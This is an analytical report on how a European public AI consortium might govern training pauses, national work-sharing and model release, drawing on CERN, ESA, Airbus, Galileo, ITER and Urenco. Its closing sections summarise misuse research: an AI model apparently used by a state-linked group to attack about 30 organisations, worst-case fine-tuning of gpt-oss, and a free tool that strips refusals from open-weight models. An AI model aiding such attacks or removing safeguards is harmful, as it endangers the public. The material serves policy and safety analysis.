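The Human Brain Project was also a grant consortium, and it faced a public revolt within a year of its start. EPFL, the Swiss university that later helped build Apertus, coordinated the project. Henry Markram, an EPFL neuroscientist, led it through an executive committee of three.

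In 2014, while preparing their application for the next phase of funding, the leaders removed a group working on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent an open letter of protest to the European Commission, and more than 700 eventually signed it. The signatories argued that the project was too narrow and its management opaque. They asked for an independent review of its science and governance, and threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not act.

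They complained that the governance concentrated control and allowed conflicts of interest. The people who set the priorities also ran laboratories that received the money, and researchers who lost their place in the core had nobody independent to appeal to.

The project's leaders replied that the critics had misunderstood its purpose. The EU paid for it from an information technology budget, and its main task was to build computing tools for neuroscientists. Cognitive research could continue in partner projects with other funding. This fairly answered some of the scientific criticism, since no project can fund every approach, but the leaders did not address who had made the decision or who could overturn it.

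The project brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed Germany's Jülich research centre, one of the project's partners. The mediation report, published in March 2015, largely supported the critics' complaints. It found that Markram chaired all of the project's decision-making and management bodies and also sat on the advisory boards to which he reported. The report recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back into the core and moving the leadership from a single university to a new legal body.

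The board of directors dissolved the executive committee that spring, and the partners later separated the body that represents institutions from the one that directs the science. In 2018 the project's executive director, Chris Ebell, left after a disagreement with EPFL over governance and strategy. A new non-profit association, EBRAINS, did not take over as coordinator until 2020.

Nobody outside the leaders' circle could review their decisions, and it took a public campaign and eight months to create such a review. That delay was tolerable in a dispute over research priorities, but it would be longer than the whole training run of a dangerous model. The executive committee's small size was not really the problem, since a project needs somebody who can decide quickly. A consortium therefore needs outside review more than it needs to spread power as widely as possible.

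### Pausing a training run

Suppose a consortium is a month into training a large model on 4,096 GPUs, the same number Apertus used. Testers find that an intermediate version gives far more help with planning cyberattacks than expected. They want to pause the run within days, until they know whether the result is real.

Pausing a training run is technically easy. Training software saves the weights at regular intervals, so an engineer can stop the run in minutes and resume it later with little lost work. It is harder to settle who has the authority to decide whether the run stays paused, because some partners will object to the delay.

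| Legal form | Who could stop the run at once | Who could then confirm or reverse the pause | Time for that decision under the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation (CERN) | Director-General | Council, by simple majority | No deadline; the Council must meet at least once a year |
| Joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | The centre that operates the machine | Governing Board, with the Commission and half of the states | No deadline; the board must meet at least twice a year, and can hold extra meetings |
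| Partnership (Airbus before 2001) | Each partner, for its own part | The main partners, by agreement | As long as they negotiate |
| Company (Airbus since 2001) | Chief executive | Board of directors | Hours or days |
| Grant consortium (standard agreement) | The team or computing centre running the job | General assembly, by two-thirds of votes cast | At least 10 days |

The CERN convention doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to pause work, but the Director-General, as the laboratory's chief executive, can presumably switch off a machine. The Council usually meets about four times a year, so the training run might stay paused for up to three months before the states discussed it. They would need a majority to restart it against the Director-General's wishes. Changing the programme's definition, for example to train a smaller model, would require 17 of the 25 states to agree.

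CERN has a faster procedure for accidents. Its safety rules give the Director-General three working days to classify an event as a major safety incident and appoint investigators. The investigators have ten days to report, and the Director-General must convene a review board within five days of their report. An AI consortium could copy this procedure almost unchanged, and the test result would then reach a review board in roughly three weeks.

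EuroHPC would supply the supercomputer but not the model, and its powers are poorly suited to responding to a model's capabilities. The Executive Director monitors how people use the supercomputers and can allocate computing time in an emergency, but the 2021 statutes list no power to withdraw computing time because of what a model can do. The Executive Director can request an extra board meeting only when a member has failed to pay, so the Commission, the chair or a majority of the states would have to request one about a model.

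A pause would probably fall under the board's general business, which includes any task that the statutes don't assign to another body. More than 30 states participate in EuroHPC, so at least 16 would have to vote for the pause, along with the Commission. The board controls only the EU's share of computing time. If the consortium was using the host country's hours, the request would have to go to that country.

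Under the old Airbus partnership, any partner could have halted production by withholding its wings or fuselage sections, but none could order the others to stop. A consortium that trains on several national machines would be in a similar position. One centre could end its part of the run, but another could carry on from a saved copy of the weights.

A company can stop a training run the fastest, because its chief executive can do so the same afternoon and its directors can hold a call that evening. But the chief executive can restart the run just as quickly, and a company with large debts has a strong reason to do so.

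In a grant consortium, the engineers would probably stop the training run informally and tell the coordinator. If a partner objected, the DESCA template allows a written vote with at least ten days to respond, or an extraordinary meeting at 15 days' notice. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM* reports that the consortium has 10 million GPU-hours in total. A run on 4,096 GPUs uses about 98,000 GPU-hours a day, so a ten-day vote would use nearly a tenth of the total, whether the GPUs kept training or sat reserved and idle. A partner might also be able to veto the pause if it was about to make them miss a deadline.

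The EU could suspend the grant, but this would be slow and would stop only the payments, so the training run could in principle continue. The standard terms allow suspension for reasons such as a serious breach of the agreement, and a worrying test result is not a breach. The funder normally has to give the partners 30 days to comment first.

OpenEuroLLM wants to publish more test results, including on AI safety. Its models so far are too small for this scenario to be realistic. EFAI has a much larger allowance and is more likely to face it.

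Under most of these forms, somebody could stop the run on the first day. The written rules are weaker afterwards, because they either set no deadline or require a large majority to act, so it matters what happens by default if the members can't agree. At CERN, the run would stay off until the states voted to restart it. In a grant consortium, the agreed schedule would still apply, so there would be pressure to resume without a decision. A consortium could address this in one paragraph of its agreement by naming a person who may pause a run and requiring a vote to restart it.

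### What EFAI and EUROPA have settled

EFAI does not yet have approved statutes. The Élysée announced that it would be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for joint projects between member states. One of OpenEuroLLM's partners, the Alliance for Language Technologies, is already an EDIC.

Under the EU's rules for EDICs, an assembly of members takes the main decisions, including those on the budget, and appoints a director who runs the organisation and represents it legally. The member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the private members pay. This matters for EFAI because companies provide most of its initial money. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that centrally managed EU programmes fund.

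The founders still have to settle most of the rules that would matter in the pause example. It is not publicly known how the seven states will divide their votes, what majority a training run or a release will need, or whether AMD and Schwarz Digits will become voting members. It is also unclear whether the director will be able to stop a run on a national supercomputer, or whether the advisory committee will have any say in safety decisions. Telecompaper reports that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027, which leaves about half a year to write these rules and get them approved.

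EUROPA is due to release its model around the same time. Outsiders know even less about how its partners make decisions, because they have not published any voting rules. Domyn, which leads the consortium, is a company, so its chief executive can probably stop its own staff's work at once. It is unclear whether the two Fraunhofer institutes could insist on a pause, or block a release, if Domyn disagreed.

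## How national interests are traded and what that costs

EFAI's seven founders also have to agree on what each country gets for its money. Besides a share in the result, governments that pay for a joint project usually want contracts for their companies, a site on their own territory, skilled jobs and influence over the project. If the project is a language model, they also want it to work well in their languages.

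Earlier multinational programmes settled competing national claims in different ways. ESA uses a formula, while Urenco ended up with an enrichment plant in each of its three founding countries. ITER let Japan name its first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

### ESA's return coefficient

About 20% of member states' contributions to ESA fund mandatory programmes, mainly science and basic technology, to which every state pays according to its GDP. The rest funds optional programmes such as rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications. Each state chooses which of these to join and how much to contribute.

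In both cases, a country's firms should receive work in proportion to what the country paid. This is industrial return, and ESA measures it with a coefficient:

return coefficient = share of weighted contracts ÷ share of contributions

A state that pays 10% of a programme's cost and receives 8% of the weighted value of its contracts scores 0.8. The ideal score is 1. A contract's weight depends on its technological interest, so a contract to develop an instrument can count for more than a construction contract of the same value.

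Suppose three states share a programme with €1 billion of weighted contracts:

| State | Share of contributions | Share of weighted contracts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 54% | 1.08 |
| B | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |
| C | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |

State C is €20 million short. If ESA awards another €100 million, C has to win €30 million of it to reach a coefficient of 1, because its 10% share would then apply to €1.1 billion. C therefore needs 30% of the next round, whether or not its firms make the best bids.

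ESA's invitations to tender often specify which countries' firms may bid, and firms choose their partners accordingly. ESA also audits companies to decide which country they belong to. It looks at where a company has its registered office, makes decisions, does research and will carry out the work. The convention quoted in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* endorses free competitive bidding, except where it conflicts with the agency's other objectives.

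CERN has a softer rule. It normally buys from the lowest bidder, but firms from countries with a poor return may match that price if their own bid was close to it.

### What the rule costs and what it secures

In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing ESA's rule. SpaceNews quotes the report as calling the rule "a source of economic inefficiency". Draghi argued that it stops a lead contractor from simply choosing the best supplier, and that it keeps many small national firms in business where a few larger ones could compete better worldwide.

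Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) agree in *Building a European competitive edge in space* that the rule has become a constraint, although they credit it with securing political cohesion and funding. They want to phase in a merit-based system. Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023, and ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA.

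Both figures are consistent with the criticism, but neither isolates the rule's effect. ESA already applied the rule when Europe had 21% of the market, and SpaceX has since introduced cheap reusable rockets. Procurement can also be slow for many reasons. Calculating the rule's cost would require knowing what ESA would have paid under open competition, and most contracts had no such competition.

The main defence of the rule is that governments pay because the money comes back. ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024) argues that abolishing the rule would put the member states' funding at risk. ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* (2024) adds that Draghi had no plan for significant new EU money to replace it. In 2022, national contributions to ESA came to €4.6 billion, while the whole EU space budget was €2.5 billion. The EU would have had to nearly triple its space budget to replace those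 contributions.

Both sides have a stake in the argument. ESA helped to found ESPI, a Vienna research institute, and Carlo Des Dorides used to run the EU's space agency, which would take over some of ESA's work under the reforms he and his colleagues propose. But ESPI has a good example in IRIS², the EU's planned network of communications satellites. The EU bought it under its own procurement rules, and ESPI reports that the process still depended on a single group of companies and came under direct pressure from governments, which caused delays and raised prices. Governments can fight for their industries without a formula, and its absence makes it harder to see how much each country's industry received.

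Individual governments watch the formula closely. The UK government announced that British firms had won an additional £112 million in ESA contracts between June 2022 and December 2024, after years in which contracts had fallen short of what Britain paid. An evaluation published by the UK government found that the value of Britain's contracts by then nearly matched its contributions.

ESA is now testing a looser version called "fair contribution", in which companies compete first and each state's payment then depends on how much its firms won. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some people in the industry doubt governments will accept this. One early test was the European Launcher Challenge, a contest for makers of small rockets, which had no return constraints, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms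 Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address* reports that states offered over €900 million, far more than ESA had asked for. This is less encouraging than it sounds because ESA had already shortlisted five companies, so governments could see whether they were paying for a firm of their own.

### The A380's wiring

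Airbus divided the work on the A380 among its home countries. France built the nose, Germany most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Airbus sent fuselage sections from Hamburg to Toulouse for assembly, then sent the aircraft back to Hamburg for its cabin and paint.

Airbus's superjumbo had 98,000 wires. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) describes how Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, asked engineers in all four countries to use the same three-dimensional design program, Catia 5. The German engineers stayed with Catia 4 and entered their work into the shared digital model in ways that distorted it. When production began in mid-2004, some wires were too short to reach the nose section, and others were too thick to bend where the model showed them bending.

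Airbus played down the trouble for two years. In October 2006 it announced the A380's third delay, pushing the first delivery to October 2007. Wiring one aircraft was taking nearly six months instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*, and the delays would cost more than $6 billion in earnings over four years. Airbus had to send more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg to Toulouse to help fix the aircraft by hand.

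The national division of work meant that German engineers could refuse the common software, but it was not enough to cause this on its own. In the same year, Airbus was on course to deliver a record 430 smaller aircraft, also from factories in several countries. The A380 was new and much more complex. Kingsley-Jones also reported other causes, including many late design changes and a schedule that required Airbus to fit out customers' cabins while it was still increasing production.

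It also limited the remedy. The head of Emirates, the largest customer, estimated that a reorganised Airbus could build aircraft 20% to 30% more cheaply, though Emirates wanted lower prices, so the estimate may be too high. Workers in Hamburg feared that Airbus would move all A380 work to France. A few days after taking over, the new chief executive, Louis Gallois, told their representative that he had ruled nothing out, but that he knew what it would mean to move work from Hamburg to Toulouse. The representative took this as a promise.

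### Galileo's failed concession

The EU originally wanted a consortium of private companies to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo's satellites, in return for a concession to run the system and earn money from users. Two groups competed for the concession until 2005, when they proposed a merger and the programme's managers accepted.

Governments then disagreed about who should belong to the merged group and where its headquarters and control centres should go. Their dispute blocked both the negotiations and the technical work from July to December 2005. A former European commissioner mediated a settlement that provided for two identical control centres instead of one working centre and a backup, with Germany and Italy each leading one part of the control system. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase*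 (2009) puts the cost of the delay and the settlement at €103 million.

Negotiations with the companies began in January 2006 and collapsed early in 2007. That autumn, EU governments decided to pay for the whole system from the EU budget. The expected cost of building it had risen from €3.3 billion to €5.6 billion, and the programme was five years late.

The auditors found that the concession was badly prepared and unrealistic, so national rivalry was not to blame for most of this. The American GPS signal was free, so nobody could predict Galileo's revenue. The companies were also supposed to bear the risk of faults in satellites that ESA had designed, and nobody had worked out who would compensate victims if the system failed.

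But bargaining between countries made the development work slower and more expensive. The cost rose by €1 billion, about a tenth of it because of the 2005 dispute. Before the work started, ESA's members had argued at length over their shares of the industrial work. Governments also agreed how the main contractor should divide the work, and ESA later found that the contractor had put this division ahead of cost and schedule when choosing subcontractors. In December 2007 ESA took over as main contractor, a change it expected to add more than €500 million to the cost.

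An AI consortium could easily run into a problem that the European Court of Auditors described in a footnote. ESA and the EU each paid for half of the development phase, and in theory ESA's return rule applied only to ESA's half. The auditors pointed out that the rule could not be limited to one half, because both halves paid for a single activity.

### ITER's components

ITER's seven members contribute mostly in kind, by building parts of the reactor and delivering them to the site in France. Each has its own agency to place the contracts. The members chose this arrangement because fusion might become a lucrative industry, and each wanted its companies to learn how to make the components.

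The members also wanted experience with the same components. Six of them made superconducting cable for the magnets, and South Korea and Europe each made part of the 5,000-tonne vacuum vessel, as Science (2014) reported. The central organisation was responsible for making the parts fit together, but it didn't control the members' agencies. When the agencies disagreed with it, some went to their governments' delegates on the ITER Council, which acted only when it was unanimous.

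By early 2014, the planned completion date of ITER, the international fusion reactor, had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. Design disputes had stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months. A review led by William Madia, who had run two American national laboratories, warned that the project "could drift out of control". It found that the project had too many senior managers, partly because their nationalities had to reflect the members' shares of the funding. ITER's council accepted all 11 of the review's recommendations, which included appointing a new director-general and reducing the number of managers.

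In-kind contributions also hide the total cost, because each member pays its own suppliers in its own currency. AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* shows the estimated US contribution rising from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2014.

A new director-general took over in 2015 and set up a joint board with the national agencies, but the schedule still slipped. Under a 2024 plan, research starts in 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* attributes the later delays to the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, and defects in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes. A project with one builder could have had all of these problems. The current director-general, Barabaschi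 (2025), reports much better performance on schedule and cost since the reset, with the seven agencies still in place.

ESPI's argument about ESA applies even more strongly to ITER. In 2014 the US senator in charge of the relevant budget threatened to eliminate the year's $150 million for the project. Most American spending on ITER goes to American laboratories and companies, and Congress seems unlikely to have been more patient about sending the same money to France. If the alternative to an inefficient reactor was no reactor, the members may have made a reasonable bargain. An AI consortium has less reason to accept such a bargain, because one country can build a respectable model alone, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

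### Which parts of a model can be divided

Data collection is easy to divide among countries because each national library knows what it holds, which publishers to approach and what local copyright law allows. If Portugal's team is six months late, the others can keep working, and the project can add Portuguese text in a later stage of training. The partners do need a common file format, common rules for removing duplicates and personal data, and someone who can reject a delivery. Otherwise their contributions would not fit together, as happened with the wiring Hamburg made for the A380.

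Language evaluation is even easier to divide among countries, because only fluent speakers can judge whether an answer in Estonian is natural or whether a refusal still works when someone rephrases the request. Applications are the easiest to divide, because once a model exists, each country can adapt it for its own schools or courts, and a failure in one country doesn't delay the others.

The training data as a whole is harder to divide, since every token in one language uses compute that could have gone to another. Suppose a state pays 2% of the cost of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and asks for 2% of the tokens, or 200 billion, to be in its language. If only 5 billion tokens of usable text exist, training would have to repeat all of it 40 times, and the later passes would add very little. Promising each state a minimum test score in its language would be better. The developers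 could then use whatever mix of data reaches those scores at the lowest cost, and OpenEuroLLM's small experimental models are a way of finding that mix.

Countries can't divide the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, among themselves. It uses a list of word pieces, and a language with few pieces on the list needs more tokens for the same sentence, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in that language. Every country has an interest in what the list contains, but the model can have only one list, and the developers have to fix it before training starts.

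A single large training run is also hard to split between computing centres, because the chips must exchange so much data. When many chips train one model, each group of chips processes different text and computes its own corrections to the weights. The groups then average their corrections before continuing. For a model the size of Apertus, one full set of corrections takes up about 140 gigabytes, which two centres with a link of 100 gigabits per second would need about 11 seconds to exchange. At the speed of the Apertus run, the chips would process 16 million tokens, a plausible amount of text between corrections, in about 5 seconds. The run would therefore take two to three times as long as it would at a single centre.

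Engineers can reduce this traffic by exchanging corrections less often, but both centres would still need compatible software and the same version of the model, and a fault at one could spoil the other's work. Using one centre with enough chips is simpler, but the other countries then have to accept that the largest and most visible part of the project happens elsewhere.

EFAI faces an accounting problem similar to ITER's, because participating countries are contributing GPU-hours on machines of very different speeds. If EFAI credits them by the hour, it will reward states for contributing time on their oldest equipment. It could avoid this by counting contributions in FLOP, much as ESA weights its contracts.

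Partners also cannot divide the decision whether a model is safe enough to release. If each of seven partners has a copy of the weights and may publish it, the most permissive partner decides for everyone, while giving each partner a veto leaves the decision to the most cautious one.

Governments may also bargain away a safety decision as part of a larger deal. The Galileo settlement of 2005 combined headquarters, control centres and company shares in one package. In a similar negotiation over a model, a government that wanted the next data centre could offer to drop its objections to a release. The partners could make this harder by agreeing on the safety threshold, and on who applies it, before negotiating over sites.

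### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's AI factories, computing centres that also support start-ups and researchers, already reflect a bargain over sites. EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024) reports that EuroHPC chose the first seven in December 2024, in Spain, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Germany, Sweden and Greece. Ten more countries joined as partners without hosting a site. The seven cost €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU.

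That is an average of about €210 million each, or roughly a twentieth of the minimum price of a single gigafactory. The spread makes sense if the aim is to help local companies, since they can work separately and benefit from staff who speak their language, but it is a poor way to prepare for one very large training run. The partnerships are more promising, since Poland, Norway, Denmark, Estonia and Czechia all joined the Finnish site, so some governments will evidently accept a share in a machine abroad.

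The gigafactory call uses a different bargain, in which the public side promises to be a customer. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), private investors build the data centre, and the EU commits in advance to buying computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. The participating states must at least match the EU's commitment.

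If a site's infrastructure costs €4 billion, the EU can commit up to €680 million. If it commits the full amount, total public funding is at least €1.36 billion. Seven such sites would take about €4.8 billion from the EU. The €1 billion it has committed so far would cover its maximum share of one site and about half its share of another. A further €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget. Gupta (2026) reports in *€50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund and the EU tech funding record* that the 27 governments failed to agree on that budget in late November.

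Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, criticises the use of public money to guarantee demand. The guarantee reduces the investors' risk, but they still need buyers for most of the capacity, and the call lets them sign up large foreign cloud companies as their main customers. Services those companies provide to their own users may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. The EU could end up helping to finance data centres for the American companies it wants to depend on less. Open Future also objects that the EU is betting on one kind of AI, which needs enormous machines.

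The first objection is the stronger one, because European demand may be too small to fill seven sites for some years, though the call requires bidders that rely on a few large customers to show how they will attract others over time. A purchase guarantee also has an advantage over grants and national quotas, because the public pays for computing time it can use. Gupta finds that EU technology programmes have tended to succeed when the EU bought the equipment itself or guaranteed a market, and to miss their targets when they relied on private investment. The EuroHPC supercomputers are among the successes. The gigafactories fall between the two groups, with a guaranteed market for perhaps a third of the cost.

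For a public consortium, the guarantee matters mainly because the EU and the states will own a block of computing time at each site. They could pool some of it for one large model, or divide it among national users in proportion to what each country paid. A government that has just promised several hundred million euros will find the second option easier to defend at home.

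## What a consortium publishes and what it protects

Publishing a model with open weights would end many of the disputes over national shares, because every partner would get the whole model. It would also give the model to everyone else, including people who want to misuse it. A model also comes with papers, data, code and test results, and the partners can publish some of these and keep the rest private.

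### The parts of a model project

| Part | Who gains most | Risk it adds | Can the developer undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Other developers and reviewers | Rivals and misusers learn better methods | No |
| Training data | Researchers, and developers working in small languages | Exposes personal, copyrighted or hazardous text | Partly: the files can go offline, but copies remain |
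| Training code | Engineers on similar projects | Low; it mostly saves others time | No, but old code soon loses value |
| Evaluation results | Users, regulators and the public | Low for scores, higher for the prompts behind them | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Researchers who study how models learn | Late ones have most of the model's abilities and no safety training | No |
| Final weights | Anyone who wants to run or adapt the model | Misuse without monitoring; safeguards that users can remove | No |

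The European Open Source AI Index is a public database that scores each model's data, weights, code and documentation separately. This is useful because developers often call a model open when they have published only the weights.

Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, need careful handling. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training has nearly all the knowledge of the finished model but has not yet been trained to refuse anything. If a consortium publishes that checkpoint next to a carefully trained assistant, people who want to misuse the model can use the checkpoint instead of tampering with the assistant. BigScience and the Apertus team both published checkpoints, which was reasonable for models with modest abilities.

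Test scores are much safer to publish than the tests. Once the questions are online, later models may train on them, and high scores would then mean little. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous instructions, they can report how often it worked without publishing the prompt.

The obstacle to sharing training data is mostly legal. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) draws on interviews with public and open-source developers. It finds that the EU has no harmonised rules for sharing training data, so each team collects and cleans its own copy of the web, which Open Future calls a waste of public resources. Other developers can, however, run the Apertus team's data scripts on public sources.

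### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's convention requires that results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available" and, in the same sentence, bars the organisation from work "for military requirements". *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes a similar commitment against military work at JINR, the international physics laboratory in Dubna, Russia, and "civil clauses" in Germany.

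At CERN, the promises to publish results and not to work on weapons support each other. Publishing makes it hard to do weapons work in secret and leaves little of value for spies to steal. The member states also gave up few secrets of their own, because the convention lets each withhold any information it considers sensitive for its security.

The duty covers results, and CERN's physicists have never taken it to require publishing everything at once. In 2020 the teams running the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider agreed to start releasing their research data about five years after collecting it, so that the people who built the detectors could use it first.

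The two promises conflict for a foundation model. A physics paper is many steps away from a weapon, but published weights are a working tool that an army can download. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use, although Meta's terms forbade it. A consortium that publishes its weights can refuse to do military work itself, but it can't promise that nobody else will use the model for it.

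### Urenco and the Khan theft

Urenco had the opposite problem, because a gas centrifuge that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The British, Dutch and West German governments wanted to share the technology among themselves and keep it from nearly everyone else. Their 1970 Treaty of Almelo set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The committee must agree unanimously before anyone transfers information from the project, licenses it or exports equipment outside the three countries.

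Under an annex on secrets, the three countries follow a common classification policy, which an agency in each country enforces. A state that receives a secret document may not lower its classification without the sender's consent. If someone loses or leaks information produced by the project, the Joint Committee must hear of it "without delay". A country that leaves Urenco must still protect what it learned there.

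Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around all this as an employee. In 1972 he took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, describes how he came to work on secret centrifuge documents because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German machine. The company let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and he walked around the production area with a notepad.

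Citizens of other countries needed the Joint Committee's approval to see such material. The energy minister, Norman Lamont, told Parliament that nobody had asked for it in Khan's case (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained the secret report of a Dutch investigation, which concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. This probably included drawings of the 4M, which was still the most modern design in 1979.

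The Dutch moved Khan off the project in 1975 because of security concerns, and he returned to Pakistan later that year. But Britain and West Germany learned what had happened only in 1979, after press reports. Lamont said that Britain had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay. Margaret Thatcher told MPs that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could watch him. Whatever the reason for the delay, the partners lost four years in which they could have tightened export controls on the parts Pakistan was buying.

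The designs spread further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, by 2004 inspectors had found centrifuge equipment in Libya clearly based on Urenco's, and an enrichment programme in Iran that used Urenco's designs.

After the affair, the Joint Committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle. This was largely true. The weakness was that each government applied the rules on its own territory, and the other two had no independent way to check. The committee responded by requiring regular reports from the national security authorities. An AI consortium would do better to give partners the right to inspect one another's security from the start, including that of subcontractors, such as companies that label data or maintain the computers.

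Secrecy still delayed the spread of centrifuge technology somewhat. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* dates the first understanding between the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands on classifying centrifuges to 1960, 15 years before Khan left. Pakistan then had to buy inverters and thousands of steel tubes abroad before it could build anything. Someone who steals model weights needs no such industry to use them, because two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a model the size of Apertus.

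### Galileo's restricted signal

Galileo offers some services to everyone, including its open signal, but reserves the Public Regulated Service for governments. This encrypted signal is harder to jam or fake, and EU Space's *Galileo Public Regulated Service* describes it as intended for security and defence.

Under the European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011), each member state decides who on its territory may use Galileo's restricted signal and for what. A national authority obtains the decryption keys from Galileo's security centre and passes them to approved users. A country outside the EU needs two agreements with the EU, one on protecting secrets and one on access to the signal. It may then get permission to make receivers, but never the security modules inside them. Britain lost its right to use the signal when it left the EU, even though British firms had helped to build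 Galileo.

This works because users receive a service, and the authority can stop supplying keys to anyone who breaks the rules. An AI developer has similar control only while it keeps the weights on its own computers.

Tiered access can also be slow to set up. Galileo's open service started in 2016, but ten years later its restricted service was still approaching its first operational stage, according to the EU's space agency (EUSPA, 2026). If a consortium wants two tiers for a model that will be out of date in a year, it has to prepare them before training starts.

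### What the licences allow

BigScience released BLOOM's weights to everyone but restricted their use. The licence, called RAIL, forbids uses such as giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and spreading falsehoods to harm others. Anyone who passes on a modified version has to include the same restrictions. The licence gives BigScience grounds to sue a company that openly breaks the terms, but it does little against a criminal or a foreign army, and BigScience has no way of seeing who is using the model.

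Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use, including commercial use. If someone asks the developers to delete their personal data, the developers can't remove it from copies of the model that others have already downloaded. They therefore offer a filter that blocks such data in the model's output, and advise users to download a new version of the filter every six months. This unusual measure is a sensible attempt to repair a model after release, but it works only for users who install it.

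OpenEuroLLM plans to publish more than most consortia. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) lists training data, processing tools, training code, test results, intermediate checkpoints and final models. European developers have already done much of this with a separate EU-funded model, which has 22 billion weights. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that they released the weights, multilingual web data and the code for training and testing.

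It is harder to know what EUROPA will publish. The contest requires an open-source model, but people disagree about what "open source" means for AI. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU fund only projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and reward projects that release more than it requires. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself. It also rules out restrictions like BLOOM's.

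Domyn's promise of a fully reproducible model goes further, because others would need the training data to reproduce it. Some of the texts Domyn expects from governments may be confidential, and it couldn't publish those. It would also have to check that the published model doesn't repeat memorised passages from them.

### How much a released model helps misusers

Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Measuring it for biological weapons is difficult because researchers can't let people make them, so they use safer substitutes.

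In 2025 Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks, on harmless tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet.

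This is only slightly reassuring. Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to show a modest effect on the whole sequence. The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025. If open-weight models are as close behind the best closed ones in biology as they are in cyber capabilities, anyone can already download a stronger model than the novices used.

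What misusers can already get elsewhere also matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model of that spring, but was perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. This is a good method for a consortium to copy because it tests what a determined misuser could turn the model into, but it is expensive and needs staff who know how to train models for dangerous tasks.

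A developer that releases a model's weights gives up much of its ability to detect and stop misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Closed weights did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic noticed it, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had been running the model on its own machines.

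### How long safeguards last

A model's refusals are easy to remove. Heretic, a free program published in late 2025, removes them automatically, and the user doesn't need to understand how it works. According to its developer, it cut the refusals of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model from 97 out of 100 harmful requests to 3, with little effect on the model's other answers.

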